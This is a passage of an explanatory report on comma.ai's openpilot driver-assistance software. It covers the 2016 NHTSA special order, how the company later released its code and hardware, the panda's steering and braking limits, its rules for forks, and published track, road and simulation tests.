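| Testing and safeguards | 5–6 | The tests or analysis behind the answer to question 4, and other safety measures, such as automatic shutoff and owner education |
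| Effects on the car | 7–9 | The supported models, any steps taken to avoid unintended effects, and what happens in an unsupported car |
| Federal standards | 10 | Any analysis of whether the device affects the car's compliance, or the reason for not doing one |
| The mirror | 11–12 | Whether the device removes or blocks the rearview mirror, and the company's position on the federal mirror standard |
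| Sale dates | 13–14 | When and where sales would start, and when shipping would start |
| Anything else | 15 | Any other information that supports the device's safety |

NHTSA could seek fines of up to $21,000 a day if Hotz failed to answer on time. Some press accounts have misstated what the fines were for. Fortune (2017), for example, reported that the agency had threatened daily fines if the company put untested technology on the road.

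Hotz cancelled the comma one the next day, 13 days before the deadline. He posted the letter on Twitter and wrote, "First time I hear from them and they open with threats". He added that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers, and that comma.ai would explore "other products and markets".

NHTSA therefore ended a product launch without making a finding about the product. Accounts from the time contain no sign that Hotz answered the agency's questions or that the agency fined him for not answering.

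### The case that Hotz should have answered

Many commentators thought Hotz had overreacted. Tatarevic, writing for the car website The Truth About Cars, estimated that Hotz could have written the answers in a day. A company about to ship a product should already have installation instructions, a user manual, a list of supported cars and a launch date, and he could have taken much of the rest from his test car's logs.

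The harder questions also had obvious safety reasons. Hotz was sending commands over the car's internal network without working with Honda to check for side effects. The device was to plug into a standard diagnostic port, so an owner could connect it to a car it wasn't designed for. It also replaced the rearview mirror, which a federal standard requires. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) called the mirror problem the design's "fatal flaw" and most of the questions "fairly pedestrian".

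Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* disputed Hotz's complaint that NHTSA had made no attempt at dialogue. It argued that a request for information is how a regulator opens a dialogue, and that nothing in the letter told comma.ai to stop its work. NHTSA also had good reason to ask questions before customers started driving with comma.ai's product, which was weeks from sale. The agency was still investigating the May 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car had failed to brake for a crossing truck while on Autopilot, a similar driver-assistance system.

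I would not rely much on the one-day estimate. The company might have been able to write down what it knew in a day, but questions 5, 8 and 10 asked about testing and analysis that it may not have done. It seems to have done little road testing. After the cancellation, The Washington Post reported a total of roughly 5,000 miles for the kit.

Hotz could have admitted to gaps in his testing and still complied, because Question 10 explicitly allowed a "no" with an explanation. But a sworn statement that he hadn't studied the device's effect on the car's required safety features would have been useful to NHTSA in a later defect case and to the lawyers of anyone hurt in a crash.

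### The case that the order deters small firms

Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, took the opposing view in *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA*. He argued that if NHTSA had made such demands earlier, Tesla's Autopilot, Mercedes's traffic-jam assistant and Cruise's kit "would never have been able to get off the ground". Tesla too had been telling drivers that they must keep paying attention, which NHTSA was now calling insufficient.

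Templeton argued more broadly that regulation tends to favor large companies, which have compliance departments and big testing teams and help to write the rules. A startup has none of these advantages, and one that relies on neural networks also cannot fully explain why its software behaves as it does. Templeton imagined a conventional program that its engineers fully understand, with one safety incident per 100,000 miles, and a neural network that they barely understand, with one per 150,000. The neural network would have a third fewer incidents per mile, but its developer would have more trouble with a regulator who asks for the reasoning behind a safety claim.

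He also compared young companies to teenage drivers. Society lets 16-year-olds drive, although they are dangerous, because they can't improve without practice. A weakness of the comparison is that a flaw in a driving program is present in every car that runs it, while a teenager's inexperience endangers only the people near one car.

The company's finances support his side of the argument. comma.ai had raised about $3 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Electrek, a news site on electric cars. Fines of $21,000 a day for not answering could have used that up in less than five months. Hotz told The Washington Post that he couldn't afford the lawyers needed to get government approval. US law has no such approval process for an aftermarket device, so he either misunderstood the order or expected more demands after he answered it.

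SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, compared the episode to "swatting a fly" and asked whether NHTSA would now claim a veto over carmakers' systems as well.

Templeton conceded that NHTSA had reason to ask about the mirror, that comma.ai was a tiny company with a radical approach, and that Tesla could answer such questions more easily. His claim about the earlier systems is hard to accept as stated. The special order demanded answers, and a carmaker with a legal department, such as Mercedes, would have supplied them rather than abandon its product.

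Hotz's argument about small firms is stronger. NHTSA could have sent the same 15 questions in an ordinary letter and kept the special order in reserve. That would have delayed the agency by about two weeks and shown whether he objected to the questions or to the threat of fines. His critics were right about what the law required of him, but a regulator that begins by demanding sworn answers and threatening daily fines should expect some small companies to quit, including some whose answers would have been satisfactory.

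### After the code came out

On November 30, 2016, about a month after the cancellation, comma.ai published its driving software for free, along with the plans for a device to run it. Hotz argued that NHTSA had no authority over him because he was no longer selling anything.

NHTSA spokesman Bryan Thomas told The Washington Post that the agency had no comment, according to the article, which Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Why A Hacker Is Giving Away A Special Code*. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told the newspaper that NHTSA could review free add-ons as well as paid ones, and urged the agency and the California DMV to keep cars with the software off the roads. Neither seems to have done so. The Truth About Cars' *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* (2016) suggested that Hotz "may have outsmarted NHTSA".

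Rich Jones tried to learn NHTSA's reasoning by filing a freedom-of-information request for every agency document that mentioned the company or Hotz. Jones filed it through MuckRock, a website that helps people obtain government records. NHTSA replied that it had searched and found nothing. Jones appealed, pointing out that the letter to Hotz was already public. MuckRock lists the request as awaiting the outcome of the appeal.

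That reply doesn't prove that NHTSA ignored the code. The search missed a letter the agency itself had released, so it could easily have missed internal emails too. The request's case number also suggests that it dates from 2016. If so, the search could have covered at most a month after the code's release.

The only public evidence of NHTSA's reaction is one "no comment" and a failed records search. In August 2017 openpilot was still available, and Hotz told Fortune that self-driving cars needed "nothing but engineers". The agency's next known action against the company is the defect investigation of September 2026.

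The silence has several possible explanations, and nothing public shows which of them mattered. NHTSA's lawyers may have doubted that free code counts as motor vehicle equipment, or the agency may have considered the matter closed once the product was gone. The immediate danger was also smaller, because the first users were probably few. Each needed a particular Honda or Acura, a OnePlus 3 phone, a 3D-printed case and a fair amount of skill. A new administration also took office seven weeks later and may have had other priorities.

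Whatever the reason, the order stopped a company from selling a finished device to customers it could have contacted in a recall, and a month later the same software was available to anyone, including people the company could not contact.

### Autopilot Buddy

NHTSA's next known case against a small seller went much more smoothly. It involved Autopilot Buddy, a $199 Tesla accessory that stopped the car from reminding drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. Its seller, Dolder, Falco and Reese Partners, marketed it as a "nag reduction device".

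In June 2018 NHTSA sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it certify by June 29 that all US marketing, sales and distribution had ended. In its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* on the product, the agency called such aftermarket devices motor vehicle equipment, and its deputy administrator, Heidi King, said that a product intended to circumvent driver attentiveness was "unacceptable".

The company stopped taking US orders within days, according to Claims Journal (2018). Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* reported that the company's website later listed the product as discontinued and that Tesla supported the action. Even this success was incomplete. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot ‘buddy’ hack to avoid ‘nag’ relaunches as ‘phone mount’* reported that the product later returned to sale under another label.

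NHTSA has no power to issue cease-and-desist orders, although it called the letter an "order" in a heading of its own advisory, and some coverage called the result a ban. As with comma.ai, the agency got what it wanted because the company gave in.

NHTSA had a much easier case against Autopilot Buddy than against the comma one. The comma one might have made driving safer or more dangerous, and the agency needed information to find out which. Autopilot Buddy's main function was to disable a safeguard, so the agency could object without asking about test results or operating conditions. It could also identify the seller, who shipped a physical product to paying customers and had no source code to publish or free-speech argument to make.

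The legal basis was less clear than the outcome suggests. The make-inoperative rule probably didn't apply, because no federal standard requires Tesla's reminder. NHTSA's advisory didn't cite a section of the Safety Act. If the seller had challenged the agency, NHTSA would probably have had to argue that the product itself was defective because it created an unreasonable risk.

According to *Autopilot Buddy Reviewed By NHTSA, Gets Banned in U.S*, an article on the website CarComplaints, the seller told customers to keep their hands on the wheel and described the product as being "for Track Use Only". Few people want a driver-assistance accessory for a racetrack, and NHTSA gave these disclaimers little weight, much as it had with Hotz's statement about driver responsibility in 2016. In both cases the agency considered how people were likely to use the product, despite the seller's instructions.

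### The same tool against Tesla

NHTSA has also sent special orders to Tesla, which show how a large company copes with the same demand. The first, from October 2021, concerned Full Self-Driving, a more advanced driver-assistance system that Tesla was testing with selected customers. NHTSA had learned that these customers had signed non-disclosure agreements that might discourage them from reporting safety problems. It demanded copies of the agreements and asked whether ordinary Autopilot users had to accept similar terms (NHTSA, 2021).

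The second order, from July 2023, concerned a setting that let drivers use Autopilot for long periods without the usual reminder to hold the wheel. Donaldson (2023), NHTSA's acting chief counsel, wrote that the setting could lead to "greater driver inattention". The agency asked how many cars had it, why Tesla had put it in customers' cars, and whether any of those cars had crashed or nearly crashed.

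A similar worry was behind the Autopilot Buddy letter, since both cases involved drivers avoiding a reminder. But NHTSA told the small company to stop selling its product, while it asked Tesla for an explanation. One reason may be that Tesla's setting was a small part of a much larger product, which NHTSA was already investigating.

| | comma.ai, 2016 | Tesla, 2021 | Tesla, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
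| Status of the product | Not yet on sale | In customers' cars | In customers' cars |
| Number of requests | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Time to answer | 14 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Maximum daily fine | $21,000 | $22,992 | $26,315 |
| What happened to the product | Cancelled the next day | Stayed in use | Stayed in use, with a later recall |

The smallest company was asked the most questions and given the least time to answer them. The maximum fines were similar in size, so they would be a much greater burden for the smaller company than for Tesla. Tesla's revenue in 2023 was about $97 billion, or $26,315 roughly every nine seconds.

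The Tesla orders also show what a company must do to respond. A responsible officer must swear that they directed a diligent search of the company's records. The company must number and index every document and list any that it withholds on grounds such as attorney-client privilege. Anyone who falsifies or withholds information may face up to 15 years in prison. But a company that can't answer a question may explain why and give an estimate. If Hotz's order came with similar instructions, he would have needed a lawyer, but he could have responded even if his safety records were incomplete.

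Neither order required Tesla to withdraw anything. The 2023 order did not compel a recall, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. That order was part of an investigation that covered 830,000 cars and began after more than a dozen Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla eventually recalled Autopilot, according to a 2024 letter to NHTSA on Senator Markey's website, but kept the system on the market. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the agency opened another investigation, into a Tesla feature, already available to customers, that drives the car with nobody behind the wheel.

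California's DMV also gave a company a chance to fix a problem before any penalty. In December 2025, it found that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla stopped using "autopilot" in its marketing there and avoided a 30-day suspension of its licenses, as S&P Global's *Tesla avoids suspension in California by stopping 'autopilot' term usage in marketing* reported.

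### How far the cases can be generalized

The cases are consistent with the idea that regulators crush small companies and negotiate with large ones, but they differ in too many ways besides company size to establish it.

comma.ai had no customers to disappoint when it received its order, whereas Tesla had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road. Any company finds it easier to cancel a product before launch than after, whatever its size. Personality may also have mattered. Tatarevic blamed Hotz's ego, and another founder with the same $3 million might have hired a lawyer for two weeks and launched in the spring. Cruise, also a startup, did get its California permit.

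The sample is also skewed toward conflict. The comma.ai order became famous because Hotz posted it online and publicly quit. If another small company had received a similar order, answered it and kept selling, reporters would have had little to write about, and judging by the MuckRock request, NHTSA's own files may be hard to search. Developers who read about Hotz and never started a company would also leave no record, so we can't tell from these cases how many people were deterred.

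These cases show that a demand for information can end a product launch even when the regulator has no power to ban the product and hasn't found anything wrong with it. They also show that a small seller may comply with a letter that has no legal force, and that a product's software can remain available after the product is withdrawn.

We don't know whether the 2016 order made anyone safer. The comma one never shipped, so it has no crash record to compare with openpilot's. NHTSA may have kept an undertested device out of several thousand cars, or it may have replaced a product from one accountable seller with home-built versions that no seller was accountable for.

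## The developers' own documents: how they changed what they released

After comma.ai cancelled the comma one, it kept developing the same technology but released it in different forms. It first published free code, then sold a dashcam, and later sold devices made to run driving software that the buyer has to install. The company and its founder openly explained the first change, but their reasons for the later ones are less clear.

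### Publishing the code

comma.ai posted openpilot's code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on November 30, 2016. The accompanying hardware plans were for a smartphone-based device called the Neo. The company kept back the driving data it had collected to train the software, according to Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016).

George Hotz gave a legal reason for the release. He told The Verge that "NHTSA only regulates physical products that are sold" and that open-source software was "a whole lot more like speech".

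Hotz was milder in a Bloomberg interview quoted in autoevolution's *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available Online for Free*. He called NHTSA's response "very reasonable" but said it had come too early, before the company was taking pre-orders, so it was "easier to just cancel, and pivot".

Hotz also had a business reason. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, reported that he wanted to copy Google, which gives away the Android phone system to keep people on its network. Each Neo would send driving data back to comma.ai, and Hotz reckoned 100 of them would make the largest self-driving network after Tesla's. He said his investors at Andreessen Horowitz "loved" the idea. VentureBeat reported that comma.ai had wanted to be the Android of self-driving cars from the beginning, so Hotz probably didn't invent this part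 of the plan as an excuse after the special order.

Within half a day, people on the project's forum were working on versions for older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. Use grew more slowly, and in August 2017 Fortune put the number of drivers using openpilot at 73.

### Who pays if free code causes a crash

Publishing the code for free also raised a legal question separate from NHTSA's powers, namely whether an injured person could sue. openpilot's MIT license disclaims all warranties, and the project page carries the notice "THIS IS NOT A PRODUCT". For *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?*, IEEE Spectrum asked several lawyers whether such wording would hold up.

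Most of the lawyers who commented on openpilot thought that users ran the code at their own risk. Lawrence Rosen, an open-source software lawyer, said the code was "not a product", and Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared it to published instructions, which the First Amendment generally protects. But Heather Meeker, another software lawyer, pointed out that a company can't use a contract to escape product liability for personal injury, and that someone who gives a product away can still count as its seller. If a court decided that openpilot was a product, its disclaimer might not help much.

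Michael Overly, a technology lawyer, raised a problem that doesn't depend on that decision. A license binds only the people who accept it, so a pedestrian or another driver could still sue the developer for negligence. Overly suggested an extra agreement in which users would promise to cover the developer's losses from such lawsuits. That would help only if the users could pay, and the damages for a serious injury can easily exceed what a car owner has.

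Hotz said he had talked to lawyers and could "easily defend against any frivolous lawsuits". He also corrected the magazine, writing that comma.ai had released the code, not him personally. The distinction matters because a company's debts don't normally fall on its founder.

### Neodriven

Releasing the plans allowed other people to sell the product that comma.ai had cancelled. Within weeks, a small company called Neodriven announced a device based on the plans, according to *Rearview mirror replacement makes your car semi-autonomous*. Neodriven's leader, Matt Schulwitz, had worked at Tesla.

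Neodriven took on most of the legal risk that comma.ai had just avoided. It offered a finished device for sale, and the device replaced the rearview mirror, which critics had considered the most obvious legal problem with the comma one. Schulwitz gave no sign of trying to avoid regulators and said he was willing to work with NHTSA, according to *Neodriven is a rearview mirror replacement that can make your car semi-autonomous*.

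NHTSA appears to have taken no public action against Neodriven, and the product seems to have had little lasting effect on the market. The agency would have had to issue another order to question the new company.

### Selling the hardware without the driving software

comma.ai returned to selling hardware in 2017. In July it released the panda, an adapter that connects a computer to a car's network. In October it added the EON, a $699 dashcam. The EON ran recording software that borrowed parts of openpilot but did not drive.

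"The Eon is a dashcam, it's not designed to drive a car," Hotz said, as techyes.pages.dev (2017) reported. He argued that connecting it to the car only gave it more data, and that developers or tinkerers could "take it from there". But the announcement said the EON was designed to be a dashcam, then almost immediately described it as more than a dashcam. Engadget's *Comma AI’s dash cams are a stepping-stone to autonomous driving* (2017) predicted that something very similar would soon drive cars. That proved correct when the EON became the standard device for running openpilot.

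Legal exposure is only an inferred motive here. Hotz talked about data and better collision warnings, and a company that wants driving footage has a good reason to sell dashcams. But the inference is strong, because a year earlier he had said that NHTSA regulated only physical products that were sold, and he was now selling one that could not steer a car when it shipped.

Later devices kept this arrangement but dropped the dashcam description. On the sales page for the *comma 3X*, the model before the current one, the company calls the device "purpose built to run openpilot", asks buyers to choose a harness for their car, and cites a top rating from Consumer Reports. In the fine print, it says the device "does not ship with software capable of controlling a car". The one-year warranty covers only hardware defects, and the company makes buyers responsible for complying with state laws on windshield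 mounting.

Again, the company doesn't explain why it ships the device without openpilot installed. A practical reason is that buyers can choose between openpilot and a fork and will start with the latest version. But comma.ai could get both benefits by installing openpilot at the factory and letting owners replace it, as computer makers do with operating systems. The fine print reads as if a lawyer helped write it, though the company hasn't confirmed this.

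### The comma four

comma.ai now makes the comma four and sells it under its own name. Setup still involves entering a web address for the software, but the marketing leaves little doubt about the purpose. The company advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and claims to rank second after Tesla in hands-free miles, the position that Hotz had hoped to reach with 100 hobbyists.

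汽车商业评论 gives commercial reasons. It describes the typical customer as someone who already owns a car, dislikes its factory lane keeping and doesn't want to buy a new car to get something better. Tesla's software works only in Teslas, and other carmakers tie their best systems to particular models, so these customers have few alternatives.

In 2016 Hotz told Korosec that the future was not in hardware. Ten years later his company gives away the software and sells a $999 device, with an optional paid subscription for services such as cloud video storage. It has moved most of the way back to the comma one, a finished product from a known seller at the same price. The main remaining difference is that the customer spends a few minutes installing the software, and the legal value of that step is doubtful.

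### How openpilot limits its own commands

openpilot's safety design assumes that the driving software will sometimes be wrong. Its purpose is to make those mistakes slow and weak enough for an attentive driver to correct.

*Safety*, a page of comma.ai's documentation, sets out two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The company says it follows ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of car electronics, and that it tests the software in simulation, on hardware and in cars before each release.

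A separate chip, the panda, enforces both requirements. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post from the EON period, explains that the panda sits between the main computer and the car and records whether the computer is allowed to control the car. Turning on cruise control allows it, and braking or cancelling cruise control ends that permission. While control is not allowed, the panda blocks all of the computer's driving commands. Even when control is allowed, the panda checks each command against limits written for that kind of car.

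The general limit for steering comes from international standards for lane keeping. At maximum steering, the car must take at least about 0.9 seconds to move one meter sideways. An American highway lane is about 3.7 meters wide and a Toyota Corolla about 1.8, so a Corolla in the middle of its lane has just under a meter on each side. In the worst case, the driver has a little less than a second before the car reaches the line. That should be enough for someone with their hands on the wheel, but a driver using the system hands-free, as comma.ai advertises it, would have very little time to spare.

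The limits for each car are in the code. These are the main ones for a 2020 Corolla in the 2025 version of opendbc:

| What the code limits | Limit | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | 1,500 units in either direction | Caps how hard the motor can turn the wheel |
| Increase in torque | 15 units per message | Takes one second to go from zero to the maximum |
| Decrease in torque | 25 units per message | Takes 0.6 seconds to return to zero |
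| Commanded torque above measured torque | 350 units | Stops the command from running far ahead of the motor |
| Acceleration | 2.0 m/s² | 0 to 60 mph in about 13 seconds |
| Braking | 3.5 m/s² | 70 mph to a stop in about 140 meters |

The torque units are Toyota's own, and the times assume 100 steering messages a second. The last two limits matter only when openpilot controls the car's speed.

comma.ai has loosened one part of this design. An older version of openpilot's safety document said that pressing either pedal would return control to the driver, which is also what the company had guaranteed for the comma one. The release notes for openpilot 0.8.14 added a setting that keeps the system engaged when the driver presses the accelerator, and the current document mentions only the brake. The company's argument was that Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise already worked this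 way. It is a reasonable comparison, and many drivers do want to speed up briefly without switching the system off. But it means that a small developer was setting its safety rules partly by looking at what larger companies got away with.

### What the limits leave to the driver

The panda can block a command that is too strong, but if the driving model fails to detect a stopped truck and sends no braking command, the panda cannot supply one. The safety model post openly states that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system.

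That is true only if the driver is watching. At 70 mph, a car will hit a stopped vehicle 140 meters ahead in about four and a half seconds if it doesn't brake or steer away. comma.ai's *Limitations* page for openpilot warns that the steering feature "may not steer to avoid stopped or slow-moving vehicles", and the crashes NHTSA is now investigating involve such vehicles.

The braking limit prevents the software from braking violently for a shadow, which could cause a rear-end collision, but it also lengthens stopping distances. A driver braking hard on a dry road could stop from 70 mph in less than half the distance that openpilot needs. According to IT之家, comma.ai acknowledges this limit on its website.

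So the design depends heavily on driver monitoring, which runs whenever openpilot is engaged. This weakens one of the blog post's main claims, that none of openpilot's "functional safety depends on the neural network". The claim is true of the panda's limits, but the first requirement the post lists is that the driver pay attention, and a neural network on the main computer has to detect when they don't.

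comma.ai keeps adjusting this system. In 2026 it released a monitoring model that was better at recognizing phones in drivers' hands. The company compared 71 devices before and after the change and reported a significant drop in phone use while openpilot was engaged. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The comparison had no control group, the period after the change lasted only 20 days, and the drivers were running development versions of the software, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. The same release also made monitoring more lenient in turns, to avoid warning drivers who were looking where the car was going, and this removed about 7 percent of all alerts.

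### Rules for forks

The license lets anyone change any of this, so comma.ai publishes rules for people who do. According to *Safety*, forks must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that changes the safety code can't use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep and pass all the safety tests, and add new ones if its changes require them.

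These rules are more permissive than the company's earlier advice in the blog post, which was to change the driving model, interface or tuning freely but "leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone". That advice was hard to follow for anyone adapting openpilot to a new brand of car, because each brand needs its own limits in the safety code. Tests are a sensible compromise because they can check automatically whether a modified version still blocks commands that are too strong, although they can't show whether someone has chosen a bad limit for a car the original developers never tested.

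The rule on driver monitoring is vaguer. It sets no minimum time before a warning, so comma.ai has to judge whether a change counts as weakening the monitoring. The company's own change for turns reduced the number of alerts, and a fork's maintainer could defend a similar change in the same way.

comma.ai enforces the rules by banning offending forks, and the people who use them, from its servers. A banned user loses online services such as stored video. The car keeps driving, because openpilot runs entirely on the device.

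Banning unsafe forks may achieve little. The project page of Apilot, a Korean fork, states that comma.ai has put it on its list of unsafe forks, that a device will be banned if it uploads data, and that users are responsible for any accident. The page advises people with doubts to install the official version. Apilot's maintainer has accepted the ban and continued the project.

As a side effect, the ban also cuts off driving data from the forks that comma.ai considers most dangerous. If one of them starts to cause crashes, the company will be among the last to see it in its records.

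comma.ai does have other options. It can sue over misuse of its trademark, since the MIT license doesn't give that away, but a maintainer can avoid the problem by choosing another name. It could also refuse to help people install unsafe forks. The installation address in sunnypilot's documentation is on comma.ai's own domain, so the company is running a service that delivers other people's software to its devices. Blocking a fork there would inconvenience its users, though they could enter a different address.

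comma.ai could be stricter and build devices that accept only safety code it has approved, much as phone makers control what runs on their phones. That would stop most casual users from weakening the limits. It would also prevent volunteers, who write most of the code that supports new cars, from testing that code without permission. And it would make it harder for the company to argue that the customer's choice of software is not its concern.

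### The main forks

sunnypilot, FrogPilot and dragonpilot are among the best-known forks. They mostly offer features and settings that comma.ai has left out, and each starts with openpilot's safety code and warnings, which stay in place unless the maintainer changes them.

sunnypilot has the clearest safety policy of the three. Its maintainers say that they follow comma.ai's safety rules as closely as they can, while changing how and when the driver assistance engages. Their documentation lists more than 336 supported models and tells users to buy a comma four, so the fork brings comma.ai hardware sales as well as risk.

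FrogPilot is popular for its large number of settings. A car running it was involved in one of the fatal crashes in NHTSA's investigation. dragonpilot is an older fork with many Chinese-speaking users. Neither appears to have a detailed safety policy separate from openpilot's, so it is hard for an owner to know which parts of openpilot's policy a particular version has kept.

Some modified versions of openpilot bypass some of the official version's safety restrictions, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation. The number of cars running these versions is unknown, and comma.ai may not know it either, because banned devices stop uploading data.

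### Data from the devices

Hotz's plan for a network that collects driving data has largely come true. According to the *openpilot* project page, openpilot uploads data to comma.ai by default, including video from the road cameras, messages from the car's network and GPS positions. Owners can turn this off. The software uploads video of the driver and sound from the microphone only if the owner opts in, and the release post *openpilot 0.10.3* asked users to opt in to help improve driver monitoring.

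Since 2016, the company has said it collects the data to train better driving models. But it also learns a lot about its devices from the data. When it investigated overheating in 2026, it could count the comma fours that had been too hot to start in the previous 30 days (there were 125) and map where they were, which few publishers of free software could do.

This makes comma.ai look much more like a carmaker than its license suggests. It can probably reach many of its users in a recall, and it may hold recordings that show whether openpilot was steering before a crash. But a comma 3X stores only about four and a half hours of footage at a time, and the video that would best show whether the driver was watching the road exists only if the driver opted in.

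### Since September 2026

comma.ai has reacted to NHTSA's defect investigation very differently from the way it reacted to the 2016 order. It did not respond to a request for comment when the investigation became public in September, according to IT之家, and it did not withdraw its product. It was still selling the comma four in late October.

The company also kept updating the software, releasing openpilot 0.11.2 on October 23, about a month after the investigation opened. Unlike in 2016, it now has tens of thousands of customers. If it withdrew openpilot, their devices would still work, and they could install one of many forks.

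Outsiders can check the public code to see whether comma.ai tightens a limit while the investigation continues. If the company retrains the driving model instead, outsiders will have to test the new version in a car to find out whether it brakes earlier.

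## Controlled tests: how well the software performs and how it fails

Researchers and consumer groups have tested openpilot on a track, on public roads and in simulation. All the tests used older versions of the software, and the best-known result is also the most favorable.

### The Consumer Reports rating

The comma two, an earlier comma.ai device, scored 78 in Consumer Reports' *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), a report written for the car industry. The device beat 17 carmakers' systems, including General Motors' Super Cruise (69), Tesla's Autopilot (57) and Mazda's, which came last with 27. The testers used a track in Connecticut and a 30-mile loop of public roads, and marked each of 36 tests from 1 to 10.

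| Criterion | Number of tests | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and performance | 20 | Lane keeping (13 tests) and speed control (7) |
| Keeping the driver engaged | 4 | Driver monitoring, and whether drivers can steer without switching the system off |
| Ease of use | 7 | Controls and displays |
| Clear when safe to use | 3 | Whether the system limits itself to suitable roads and explains its limits |
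| Unresponsive driver | 2 | How soon a warning sounds, and what the car does if the driver ignores it |

Consumer Reports fitted the comma two to a 2020 Toyota Corolla and gave it nearly twice the score of the same model with Toyota's own system, which scored 40. The two cars had the same steering and brakes, so the improvement came from comma.ai's device and software.

The testers considered the infrared driver-facing cameras of the comma two and Super Cruise the best driver monitors. The comma two was also among the best at staying in its lane. The testers disliked that it accelerated and braked harshly and offered only one following distance. They also marked it down for switching off when the driver pressed the accelerator, a behavior that comma.ai later made optional.

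The choice of car probably helped. Stumpf (2020), in *Consumer Reports Ranks This Aftermarket Driver Assistance Kit Above Tesla Autopilot*, warned that openpilot's performance "can vary drastically from car to car". Stumpf had used it in a Honda Odyssey and thought a Corolla would give a better experience than a Honda Accord, because Honda may limit steering torque more tightly.

The rating is also weak evidence of how well the software avoids the type of crash that NHTSA is now investigating. The seven speed-control tests covered such things as smoothness, following distance and the response to cars cutting in, but none involved approaching a vehicle that had already stopped.

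Consumer Reports never put the comma two in its main public ranking. The October 2020 ranking covered only the 17 factory systems and put Super Cruise first, as Insurance Journal reported. The 2023 ranking had no comma device either. Ford's BlueCruise led it with 84 points, and Toyota's system had risen to 65, according to Autoblog (2023). Consumer Reports had increased the number of tests to 40 by then, so the comma two's 78 isn't directly comparable with BlueCruise's 84. The comma two's rating is best read as evidence that a small company could match or beat carmakers in 2020, but it doesn't show how the comma four compares with a new car.

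### Road tests in Shanghai

In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested openpilot on highways and city streets in Shanghai to see whether one $999 device could provide Level 2 driver assistance. They concluded that it could, at least on highways and other simple roads. It followed the car ahead at speeds from 20 to 120 km/h in most cases, handled stop-and-go traffic, and slowed immediately when a car in front braked suddenly at low speed.

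Openpilot did much worse in complicated traffic. The researchers recorded cases in which it failed to identify traffic cones, pedestrians and bicycles, reacted too slowly to a car cutting in close, lost track of a car that turned quickly, and failed to detect a vehicle ahead at night. On two-way streets without lane markings, the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision.

They also parked the test car behind another car and compared openpilot's estimate of the gap with the real distance.

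| Actual distance (m) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate (m) | 10.4 | 19.6 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 51.8 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 63.9 |

Chen, Tang and colleagues considered openpilot's distance estimates accurate up to about 50 meters. Beyond that, openpilot placed the other car too close, which is safer than placing it too far away because it should lead to earlier braking. But the estimates also became less steady, and at 70 meters they typically varied by about 8 meters within a few seconds.

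Fifty meters is too short to stop from highway speed at openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s². A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At openpilot's limit, it can stop within 50 meters only from about 42 mph or less, even with no delay before braking. From 70 mph it needs 140 meters, well beyond the range the researchers tested.

Part of the study used recorded video, which is cheap and safe but can be misleading. When a model drives on a recording, its mistakes don't change the car's path, so it never has to recover from them. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), comma.ai reported that the model that predicted recorded driving most accurately failed when it had to drive in a simulator, so an inspector who relied on recordings could have approved the worst of the models.

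### Simulated crashes and false inputs

A more recent study, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), tested openpilot 0.9.7, then the latest stable version, in a driving simulator. The researchers first ran the software without introducing any faults. The simulated car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six situations, with 20 runs of each.

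Across five of the situations, openpilot crashed in 2 of 100 runs. In the sixth, the car ahead braked suddenly from 30 mph to a stop, and openpilot hit it in 10 of 20 runs. The collision warning sounded, but the car was still going too fast to stop in the distance left. The crashes happened mainly on a curve, so the result may reflect one difficult road layout more than sudden stops in general.

The researchers then simulated the effect of misleading images that make the software misjudge the road or the distance to the car ahead. Without safeguards, every run ended in a crash. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 40 to 69 percent of these crashes, depending on the type of error. Faster reactions helped, but when the software misjudged the distance, even a driver who reacted in one second prevented only about half the crashes.

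Automatic emergency braking prevented all the crashes caused by false distance data when it had its own sensor, but only 19 percent when it relied on the same data as openpilot. This is a good reason to leave a car's factory emergency braking on, which openpilot's experimental speed control doesn't always do.

Two earlier studies found related weaknesses. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) found that faulty sensor data could make openpilot issue unsafe commands despite its driver alerts, and that the software might not detect some of the resulting hazards. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated crash with a cyclist. When the cyclist was 2.9 meters ahead, the radar reported 3.9 meters and the camera reported 11.8 meters with low confidence. The code that combined the two used the camera's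 reading and treated the lane as empty.

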